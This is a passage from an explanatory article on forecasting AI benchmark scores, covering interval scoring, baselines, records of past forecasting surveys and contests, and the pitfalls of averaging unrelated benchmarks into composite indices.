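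In principle, a forecaster could add the computation used per answer as a second input. Pimpale and colleagues suggest this as a next step, but it requires data on how much each model used, and developers set and report this in different ways. Developers can forecast their own models' scores more easily because they know their own compute and can train a series of small models with the same method before the large one, as OpenAI said it did for GPT-4.

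Outsiders can still forecast a score from release dates or from scores on other benchmarks. But a forecast based on release dates extrapolates a trend over time, so it can fail for the same reasons as any other extrapolation.

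## Attaching probabilities to a forecast and checking it against outcomes

A forecast score of 73% in six months is consistent with either a 2% or a 20% chance of a score above 90% by then, and a company with a security rule that takes effect at 90% needs to know which chance it faces.

### From one number to a distribution

Suppose the best score on a made-up benchmark is 50% and has been rising by a sixth of a logit a month. Six more months at that pace add 1 logit, which gives a forecast of 73%. Backtests are the most direct evidence of the likely error. The forecaster uses the same kind of curve to forecast six months ahead from several past dates on several benchmarks, and records each error. Errors are easier to compare in logits, because 0.6 logits is about 15 points at a score of 50% but only about 5 points at 90%. The forecaster also has to base each benchmark's ceiling on what people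 knew at the time, since using a ceiling from a later audit would make the old forecasts look too good.

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 logits, 80% of outcomes should fall within 0.77 logits (1.28 × 0.6) of the forecast. This range corresponds to scores from 56% to 85%.

When two curves or two ceilings are plausible, keeping both and giving each a weight is better than averaging their predictions. The two logit lines for OSWorld gave 88.1% and 95.6% for the end of 2026. Their average, 91.9%, is impossible under the 90% ceiling that the lower line assumes.

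Benchmark scores sometimes jump suddenly, though backtests on a handful of benchmarks may not include a jump. The best score on MATH went from about 7% to 50% in one step in the summer of 2022, with Google's Minerva, and the best score on FrontierMath went from 2% to about 24% in December 2024, with o3. A reader of Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives another example, LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, on which scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. These rises are 2.6, 2.7 and 2.5 logits, so it is reasonable to allow for a jump of 2.5 logits in a forecast. All three started below 10%, and a benchmark already at 50% may be less prone to jumps.

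The best published score can also stay the same, either because no model beats it or because nobody tests the model that would. In a 2025 survey by the website AI Digest, the final figure for RE-Bench came from Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI then dropped that category. A question should therefore specify whether a lack of new results counts as no change or makes the question void.

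The forecaster can now combine the cases. The weights below are illustrative, and in practice they would come from counting how often each case occurred on comparable benchmarks.

| Case | Weight | Central score | 80% interval within the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues, with the usual errors | 75% | 73% | 56–85% |
| A new method causes a jump of 2.5 logits | 10% | 92% | 85–96% |
| No new record, or none published | 15% | 50% | none |

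The combined median is 72%, almost the same as before, but the 80% interval widens to 50–89%. The chance of a score above 90% rises from about 2% to about 9%, nearly all of it from the jump. The chance that the best score stays at 50% is about 19% rather than 15%, because a best score cannot fall, so the roughly 5% of trend-case outcomes below 50% also count as staying at 50%.

Surveys usually collect less than a full distribution. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) often asks for 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's three numbers by least squares and then pool the curves. They use a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, or a gamma distribution, which has no upper limit. This method is sensible for most questions, but neither curve can put a 19% chance on one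 exact score.

### Coverage and a scoring rule

The coverage of a set of forecast intervals is the share that contain the outcome. If someone gives many 80% intervals, about 80% of them should contain the outcome. If only half do, the intervals are too narrow, and if nearly all do, they are too wide.

Coverage alone is easy to cheat. A forecaster could answer "0% to 100%" on eight questions out of ten and give absurdly narrow intervals on the other two, and would get coverage of exactly 80% without knowing anything. A scoring rule prevents this by rewarding narrow intervals as well as correct ones. For an 80% interval from *l* to *u* and an outcome *x*, the interval score is

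*S* = (*u* − *l*) + 10 × (distance from *x* to the interval),

where the distance is zero if *x* lies inside. Lower scores are better. For other intervals the multiplier is 2/α, where α is the probability left outside, so a 90% interval has a multiplier of 20.

With a multiplier of 10, a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the 10th and 90th percentiles of what they really believe. Lowering the bottom of the interval by 1 point always adds 1 point for width, and it removes 10 points of penalty whenever the outcome falls below the bottom. These effects balance when the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the bottom. The same reasoning applies to raising the top.

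The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Three made-up forecasts would have scored as follows.

| 80% interval | Width | Penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–90% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 85–91% | 6 | 41 | 47 |
| 0–100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The narrow interval missed by only 4.1 points but scored much worse than the cautious one. It scored better than the interval that covered every possible score.

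### Two baselines

A forecast's score of 20 means little without a baseline. One simple baseline forecast assumes that the best benchmark score will not change, and another continues that score's recent trend in logits. Each needs an interval based on its own past errors, so that all forecasts can be scored by the same rule. A complicated method adds nothing if it can't beat both baselines over a reasonable number of questions.

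Both baselines failed on MATH. The best score was 6.9% in August 2021 and 50.3% at the end of June 2022. For June 2023, the no-change baseline gives 50.3% and the logit trend gives about 95%. The outcome was 69.6%, so the no-change baseline was 19 points too low and the logit trend was 25 points too high. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the outcome was at the 41st percentile of his own forecast, so his median was only a little too high. A trend fitted through a jump projects another jump, which a human forecaster can see is unlikely.

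Across many subjects, though, people find the baselines hard to beat. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their answers with the outcomes of 38 questions, most of them not about AI. Individual forecasters failed to beat either baseline. The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual forecaster. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline, but no evidence that it beat the trend baseline.

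The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The best scores on new AI benchmarks change quickly, so the no-change baseline is much weaker for them, and extrapolating the trend is the harder baseline to beat.

### Large underestimates from 2021 to 2024

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group ran one of the first contests to forecast AI benchmark scores, through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both in the far tails of the forecasters' combined probability distribution. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark, but slower on recognising deliberately distorted images.

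Two circumstances help explain the miss. The MATH result came out on the day the question closed, so the forecast would have looked fairly good if the deadline had been one day earlier. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution could be. But Steinhardt had paid another forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit, and the 50.3% reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

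One reader of his account pointed out that researchers had published hardly any attempts at MATH when the contest began. A score of 7% after so little effort is weak evidence about what a determined attempt could reach, so the forecasters should have assigned much more probability to high scores.

In the second year, forecasters who followed AI more closely generally ranked higher. Steinhardt judged that the public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as he did, followed by the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the tournament's superforecasters, and then Hypermind. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that simply combining two existing models would give 74.2%. He based the ranking on only two benchmarks, and for the tournament he had to use Metaculus' later forecasts in place of outcomes that were not yet known.

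Those outcomes confirmed that the tournament's participants had expected too little. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

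The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI. In the tournament's first stage, in July 2022, their 95th percentile forecast for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%, only 5 points above what Minerva had just achieved. Many of them had probably not heard of Minerva yet.

### The 2025 survey

AI Digest's survey asked participants to predict scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. About 420 people took part, mostly readers of AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. The table gives the starting values they saw, the median forecasts and the outcomes. About a third of participants also gave optional 80% intervals.

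| Benchmark | Start (after o3) | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. The no-change baseline, which assumes scores stayed where they were after o3, would have missed by 30. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters only narrowly beat the baseline, missing by 7.1 points compared with 9.2.

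About 81% of the 684 intervals given for the five benchmarks contained the outcome, which also looks good (some counts may predate the correction to OSWorld). But all the intervals for one benchmark are checked against the same outcome, so one surprise makes many of them miss together. If Cybench had stopped at 62%, far more of its intervals would have contained the outcome, even though the participants would have been no better at judging their own uncertainty.

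The largest miss, 20 points, was on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. Some participants argued only that the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate past scores. Others expected companies to hold back high scores because these might draw attention to their models' ability to mount cyberattacks. Epoch AI concludes from these comments that participants overestimated the companies' reluctance. The actual score came from Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had set up, so the miss amounts to about eight tasks.

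On SWE-bench Verified, the participants forecast a best score of 88%, but the actual best was 81%. They argued that reasoning models suited coding tasks, that companies competed hard on this benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly from about 70% to the ceiling, which they put near 90%. Epoch AI finds these arguments broadly right and doesn't know why the score wasn't higher. Chance may partly explain it, since the best score is the highest from only a few releases. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% the following June, so the forecast was at most about six months early.

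Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, graded her forecasts of 13 December 2024 in Planned Obsolescence. She judged that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3's result came out about a week after she answered.

### How o3 changed the FrontierMath forecasts

OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score while the survey was open, less than two months after the benchmark came out. AI Digest later updated the starting value on its form. This created a rough natural experiment. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 participants answered before the announcement and 275 answered after it.

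According to Epoch AI, the median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median from after it was about 10% too high. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right only because it combined the two groups, so it isn't evidence that people can forecast FrontierMath scores to within a point.

People who answered after o3 may have expected more jumps of the same kind, but the score rose only from 24% to 40.7% in a year. That is a gain of 0.8 logits, compared with 2.1 for OSWorld. The gain is small partly because the first figure is OpenAI's and the second is Epoch AI's. Measured from Epoch AI's 18.7% for o3, it is 1.1 logits, still less than half the o3 jump.

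The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey made a similar mistake. In May 2025 he expected the score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year and considered 75% reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that mastered both would score around 75%. But these levels did not match how difficult the problems were for models, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without a full solution. He also thinks he read too much into o3. A Metaculus question with a higher threshold, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, resolved to no, with the best score less than half the threshold.

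### Other forecasts for 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

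That figure depends on how they combined the 15 predictions. Averaging within each category first gives 58–66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly as expected. The pace for METR's 80% time horizon was 104% of the prediction, or 66% using the curve on the graph they originally published, which contained an error. An overall pace conceals the difference between a benchmark that barely moved and predictions that were right on schedule.

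LEAP's experts have instead mostly underestimated progress. The panel combines over 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry staff, with 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected models to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Epoch AI declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

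In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

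However, the set contained only 15 problems, so an error of 19 points is about three problems. A reader of the institute's post notes that the best earlier models had each solved one problem, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Together, the earlier models had solved three different problems, so a forecaster using this combined count would have started from 20% rather than 7%.

The panel's forecast of METR's time horizons is a better test of the trend baseline. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours on 8 May. The experts' median implied a rise of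 1.9 hours by the end of the year, and 1.6 hours of that rise had happened before the survey ended.

If the horizon doubled every seven months, as METR's 50% horizon has since 2019, it would grow from 1.5 to about 3.4 hours by the end of December, which matches the experts' median. The tenfold annual growth seen since 2024 would give about 7.5 hours. The experts therefore gave little or no weight to the faster recent trend. The year isn't over, so we know only a lower bound on the outcome.

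Cotra's 2026 forecast for the 50% horizon had a similar problem. In January she gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40, alongside a forecast for the ECI. She started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised it to account for faster recent growth. Within two months, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. The interval on METR's estimate was very wide, so she relied partly on the raw results, in which the model had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. It may be impossible to check her original forecast, because METR's tasks stop giving reliable measurements at 16 hours.

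She had also given AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by December, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. She reports in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that by mid-August models had clearly done two of the easier tasks (finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad) and probably a third. They had arguably done one harder task, producing a publishable mathematics paper. She estimates that milestones are arriving 30–50% faster than she predicted. Still, the count so far is compatible with her probabilities, which imply about four successes among the easier tasks and one among the harder ones by December.

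AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Its questions resolve on data up to 31 December, so there are no final results yet. A matching Manifold prediction market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, gives a 70% chance that the doubling time will be below 4.5 months and a 5% chance that it will be above seven. Its traders put far more weight on the recent pace than LEAP's experts did.

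### Why the record is mixed

A long horizon explains some of the large underestimates, but not all. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted scores two years ahead, and unexpectedly fast progress causes a larger error over two years than over one. But the 2021 contest covered less than a year and had the worst miss on MATH, while the 2025 survey covered a full year and was fairly accurate.

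The groups also differed. AI Digest's participants followed AI closely and expected fast progress, whereas superforecasters and LEAP's economists had less reason to know the latest results. This fits the ranking in Steinhardt's second year. But expecting fast progress in general didn't make people more accurate. In the 2025 survey, participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39).

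Forecasters' knowledge when they answered seems to matter more. In 2021, they had a score of 7% on MATH and almost no earlier scores to go on. Two thirds of the participants in 2025 already knew about o3, the year's biggest surprise on FrontierMath, when they answered. Those who answered earlier underestimated FrontierMath, much as the 2021 forecasters had underestimated MATH. The inaccurate forecast for LiveCodeBench also started from a very low score. When the best score is below 10%, a forecaster should probably give a wide interval with a long upper tail, even if the central forecast is modest.

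Participants overshot on SWE-bench Verified, where the score was already high. It stood at 72%, and they saw a ceiling near 90% and assumed the score would get there within a year. The S-curve supports expecting a rise but doesn't show when it will happen. A safer forecast would have put the median a few points lower and kept 88% well inside the interval.

### Five benchmarks are fewer than five tests

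Five good forecasts for 2025 are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than they might seem, because the benchmark scores are correlated. One strong model can set records on several benchmarks within a week, and a pause at one large company can delay records on all of them. Epoch AI notes that scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath are fairly closely correlated with scores on the other three benchmarks.

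By the same reasoning as for averages of tasks, *n* questions whose forecast errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones for judging whether forecasts are too high or too low on average. With five questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5/3, or 1.7. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 2.8. Nobody can estimate the true correlation from a single year, and the misses on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified went in opposite directions, so it is certainly below 1. Adding more participants does not help, because 420 people who forecast the same five outcomes still provide only five outcomes.

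The same reasoning applies to failed forecasts. If the four results in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were independent, multiplying their probabilities gives a joint chance of about 1 in 500 for the experts and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. If one cause, such as faster progress in language models generally, produced all four results, the joint chance could be as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. In that case, the forecasters were still surprised, but by something closer to one event than four.

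A forecaster's rank in a single survey can also depend on a general tendency to guess high or low. AI Futures Project staff did well in 2025, with Jonas Vollmer placing 10th out of 413. Compared with other participants, they were especially good on Cybench, where high guesses scored well. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and two colleagues did worst on RE-Bench, and all three had guessed too high on those questions.

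The remedy is to collect outcomes over several years and for many kinds of question. In a larger attempt, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to over six years (Open Philanthropy, 2023). By June 2023, 69 of them had clear outcomes, enough to compare accuracy across horizons and subjects.

### Why accuracy on scores did not extend to revenue

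Respondents to the 2025 survey also forecast the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome, the lowest share for any question.

A bad starting value accounts for some of the error. The survey gave $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but a better figure for the end of that year is about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. Applying the same multiple to the better figure gives about $22 billion, so the old data explain roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. Some participants may also have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, but of the 33 who explained their answers, only two clearly did.

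The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, as it had before, but it grew 4.8-fold. Revenue depends on prices, how many customers find a model useful and whether a company has enough computers to serve them, and benchmarks measure none of these. Revenue also has no ceiling, so a forecast can fall short by any amount.

Revenue does not seem to have followed benchmark scores closely, since two forecasts that were too high on scores were too low on revenue. Cotra overestimated most of the benchmarks but predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. *AI 2027* was more than 10 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and slightly too low on OpenAI's revenue, which it put at $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion. Its revenue forecast was much closer than the survey's, perhaps because it was written several months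 later, with newer figures to start from.

Other forecasts of real-world effects were too low or too high. The median participant gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. Participants expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests collecting more data on such outcomes, since participants had much less to extrapolate from than for benchmark scores.

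## Averaging scores from unrelated benchmarks

The simplest composite index is a weighted average. If a model scores *s*ᵢ on benchmark *i*, its index value is

*I* = *w*₁*f*₁(*s*₁) + *w*₂*f*₂(*s*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*s*ₙ),

where each function *f*ᵢ converts a score to a common scale and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. Whoever builds the index has to pick the benchmarks, the conversions and the weights, decide whether adding is right at all, and do something about scores that nobody has measured. Each decision can change which model comes first, even if every score is correct.

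### Rescaling can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, while model B scores 80% and 28%. A has the higher raw mean, 55 against 54. Because score levels differ so much between the two benchmarks, someone building an index might first divide each score by the best score on that benchmark. A then gets 1 and 0.71, and B gets 0.89 and 1, which puts B well ahead with a mean of 0.94 against 0.86.

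Dividing the easy benchmark's scores by 90 and the hard benchmark's by 28 makes a point on the hard one count 3.2 times as much as a point on the easy one. A leads by 10 points on the easy benchmark and B leads by 8 on the hard one, so B wins whenever a hard point counts for more than 1.25 easy points. The raw mean counts them equally, so A wins. Other reasonable methods also differ on which of these two models ranks higher.

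| Method | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of raw scores | 55 | 54 | A |
| Mean after dividing by the best score | 0.86 | 0.94 | B |
| Geometric mean of scores | 42.4 | 47.3 | B |
| Geometric mean of error rates (lower is better) | 28.3 | 37.9 | A |
| Mean of logits | 0.41 | 0.22 | A |
| Benchmarks won | 1 | 1 | neither |

Logits are useful for extrapolating one benchmark, but in an average they give small differences near the ceiling a lot of influence. A rise from 98% to 99% counts about 18 times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%, even though it is within the noise on most benchmarks. Another common conversion subtracts the models' average score on each benchmark and divides by their standard deviation. This gives every benchmark the same spread, including a saturated one where the differences are mostly due to chance.

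People who build country indices also have to decide how much gains near the top of a scale should count. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses a technology index as its running example. That index takes the logarithms of telephone and electricity use, so further gains count for less in countries that already use a lot of both. Logits do the opposite near the top of a benchmark, where they make further gains count for more.

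### Arithmetic and geometric means

The geometric mean multiplies *n* scores and takes the *n*th root:

*G* = (*s*₁ · *s*₂ · … · *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for computer benchmarks, where people often divided each machine's results by those of a reference machine before averaging. They argued that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions.

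When scores are divided by a reference model's scores, the choice of reference can change which model has the higher arithmetic mean. For example, model C scores 80 and 20 on two benchmarks, and model D scores 40 on both. With C as the reference, D gets 0.5 and 2, an arithmetic mean of 1.25, so D looks 25% better than C. With D as the reference, C gets 2 and 0.5 and looks 25% better than D. The geometric mean gives a tie in both cases, because dividing all scores on a benchmark by the same number changes every model's geometric mean by the same factor.

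The geometric mean is consistent, but the arithmetic mean is a better summary when the total has a meaning, as it does for running times. Suppose one computer runs two programs in 1 and 100 seconds, and another runs them in 10 and 20. The first has the better geometric mean (10 seconds against about 14), but someone who runs each program once waits 101 seconds on the first computer and only 30 on the second.

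Points on FrontierMath and OSWorld don't add up to a natural total, so this objection matters less for AI benchmarks, but the geometric mean has other problems. It depends on ratios, so a rise from 2% to 4%, which is one extra task out of 50, counts as much as a rise from 45% to 90%. A single zero makes the whole index zero. The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only when the builder rescales a benchmark's scores by multiplying or dividing them all by the same number. Switching from scores to error rates reverses the order of A and B in the table above, and subtracting the score expected from guessing can also reverse it.

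### Weights and saturated components

Equal weighting is a judgement that a point on one benchmark matters as much as a point on any other. It also makes a subject's share of the index depend on how many benchmarks the builder includes for it. Two coding tests and one science test give coding two thirds of the index, and a third coding test raises its share to three quarters. Leaving out a benchmark gives it a weight of zero, which is a stronger judgement than most people make when they set weights explicitly.

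A benchmark's influence on the ranking can also differ greatly from its stated weight. If an index weights two tests equally, and the leading models all score between 92% and 95% on the first and between 20% and 60% on the second, the first test can separate two models by at most 1.5 index points and the second by up to 20. The first test then has almost no effect on the order of these models, even though it makes up half of the index.

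A saturated component affects the trend as well. The table shows a made-up index of four equally weighted benchmarks, two easy and two hard.

| | Each easy benchmark | Each hard benchmark | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| After one year | 95% | 30% | 62.5% |
| After two years | 97% | 60% | 78.5% |

On the hard benchmarks, the annual gain rose from 20 points to 30, though in logits it was nearly steady, at 1.35 and 1.25. The average across all the benchmarks rose by 32.5 points in the first year and 16 in the second, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that progress had halved. Once benchmarks with half of the weight are near their maximum scores, the average can rise only half as fast as the scores on the rest. The index's builder can replace the saturated tests with harder ones, but old and new index values are then comparable only if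 someone runs the old models on the new tests.

### Missing scores

Few models have a score on every benchmark. Suppose model E scored 85% on the easy benchmark and nobody has tested it on the hard one. Averaging the available scores gives E 85, far above A's 55, although E did worse than A on the only test they both took. Counting the missing score as zero gives E 42.5, which penalizes it for not having been tested.

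Leaving E out avoids both errors, but an index that includes only fully tested models may cover very few models. The builder can also estimate the missing score from E's other results. Krumdick and colleagues found that the best methods for this were off by about 7 percentage points on average, under favourable conditions. An error of that size on one of two benchmarks moves E's index score by 3.5 points, which is more than the gap between A and B.

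Missing scores are unlikely to be random, since developers have a reason to publish the results that make their models look good. An average of published scores will then be too high for the developers who publish most selectively. Indices that estimate each benchmark's difficulty from the data can use incomplete tables without treating easy and hard tests as equal, but selective publication can bias them too.

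### Benchmarks as voters

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed on several popular machine-learning benchmarks that choosing different tasks could significantly change which method looked best. Later researchers asked whether combining tasks in a better way would help. Many of them turned to social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into a group decision. They treated the benchmarks as voters and the models as candidates.

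Averaging scores can be seen as a voting rule. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) points out that the mean implicitly follows a utilitarian principle, since it adds up scores as if they were amounts of welfare. The paper proposes ranking models with established voting procedures instead. Procedures that use only each benchmark's ranking of the models have the advantage that scores don't need to be rescaled.

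But rankings have their own limits. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with at least three candidates, no method that uses only rankings can always meet these four conditions:

- Universality: the method produces a consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Pareto efficiency: if every benchmark puts A above B, the index does too.
- Non-dictatorship: no single benchmark settles the order of every pair of models regardless of the rest.
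- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark orders A and B, and not on any third model.

The simplest method, a majority vote on each pair of models, fails the first condition. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HELM, a large suite that records speed and other measures as well as accuracy. The three voters are accuracy, speed and brevity on one set of logic questions. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model loses to another by two votes to one, so none can come first.

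Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. They searched for combinations of measures that produced a cycle, so a typical combination may not produce one. Accuracy and speed also conflict more than two tests of accuracy usually do.

HELM avoids cycles by ranking models on their win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that a model wins across all tasks. Zhang and Hardt (2024) show in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that this method fails the last condition, using an example with nine tasks and three models. From best to worst, four tasks rank the models 1, 2, 3, three rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie for first place with 10 wins each, and model 3 has 7.

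Then a fourth model is added, which doesn't change the order of the other three on any task. Model 2 beats it on all nine tasks and model 1 beats it on six. This breaks the tie between them, because model 2 now has 19 wins and model 1 has 16. (The paper's fraction for model 1 corresponds to 17 wins, apparently an error, but the order is the same.) Using real data, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models by their average position on three measures. When they added one more model, existing models swapped places in 44 of 57 subjects.

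Arrow's theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, but real rankings may be more orderly. Gordienko and colleagues tested whether models could be arranged in a line so that each measure's ranking peaks at one model and falls with distance on either side. When they can, majority voting produces no cycles. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures. Anyone building an index with majority votes can run the same check first, although adding a model later may break the pattern.

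### What changes when the scores are numbers

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out averaging raw scores, because an average uses more than rankings. An average can be computed for any complete table of scores. A model that scores higher on every benchmark gets a higher average, and no benchmark decides every comparison if the others have some weight. Two models' averages don't depend on which other models are in the table. However, the index builder has to assume a fixed exchange rate between points on different benchmarks, which Arrow's voters don't need because they only rank the options.

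Rescaling can again let a third model change the order of two others. After division by the best scores, B led A by 0.94 to 0.86. Suppose a specialist model then scores 10% on the easy benchmark and 90% on the hard one. This raises the best score on the hard benchmark from 28% to 90%, so A's mean falls to 0.61 and B's to 0.60. A now leads B, although the specialist itself comes last with 0.56. An index builder can prevent this by dividing by reference values that stay fixed when new models are added.

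Zhang and Hardt measured how unstable existing suites are. They first needed a measure of diversity, or how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. For *n* tasks and *m* models it is

*W* = 1 − 12Σ/(*n*²(*m*³ − *m*)),

where Σ is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total of ranks and the average total. With two tasks that rank three models identically, the totals are 2, 4 and 6, so Σ is 8 and *W* is 0. If the two tasks rank them in opposite orders, all the totals are 4, so Σ is 0 and *W* is 1.

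They measured sensitivity as the largest change in the final ranking that a supposedly irrelevant change can cause. For suites that use rankings, they added weaker models. For suites that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random ones, which lowers the scores on that task without changing the order of the models. Across seven suites that average scores and eleven that use rankings, more diversity went with more sensitivity. No suite had a better trade-off between diversity and stability than the straight line between a suite that repeats one task, which is perfectly stable but has no diversity, and a suite with random rankings.

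Some of this trade-off is inevitable. If every task ranks the models in the same order, no positive weights can change that order, so a suite can be unstable only if its tasks rank models differently. Random answers can also affect an average in a meaningful way. If half of the easy benchmark's answer key becomes random and guesses never succeed, A's score there falls from 90 to 45 and B's from 80 to 40. The means are then 32.5 and 34, which puts B ahead. Halving the benchmark's weight would have the same effect on the order, so the change matters if the builder chose that weight deliberately. The measure also reports the worst case, so an ordinary revision may have a much smaller effect. The instability is still a good reason to distrust small gaps in a broad average.

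Developers can also exploit the way an index combines scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on a suite's own datasets as a way of manipulating the vote, and assigns each dataset a cost of manipulation. A developer who is 2 points behind in an average of ten equally weighted benchmarks can catch up by gaining 20 points on one of them, and will presumably choose the one cheapest to train for.

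### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a widely visible average and revises it often. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations for version 5.0.1, released in November 2026, grouped into four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Evaluation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% |
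| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (tasks across business software) | 5% |
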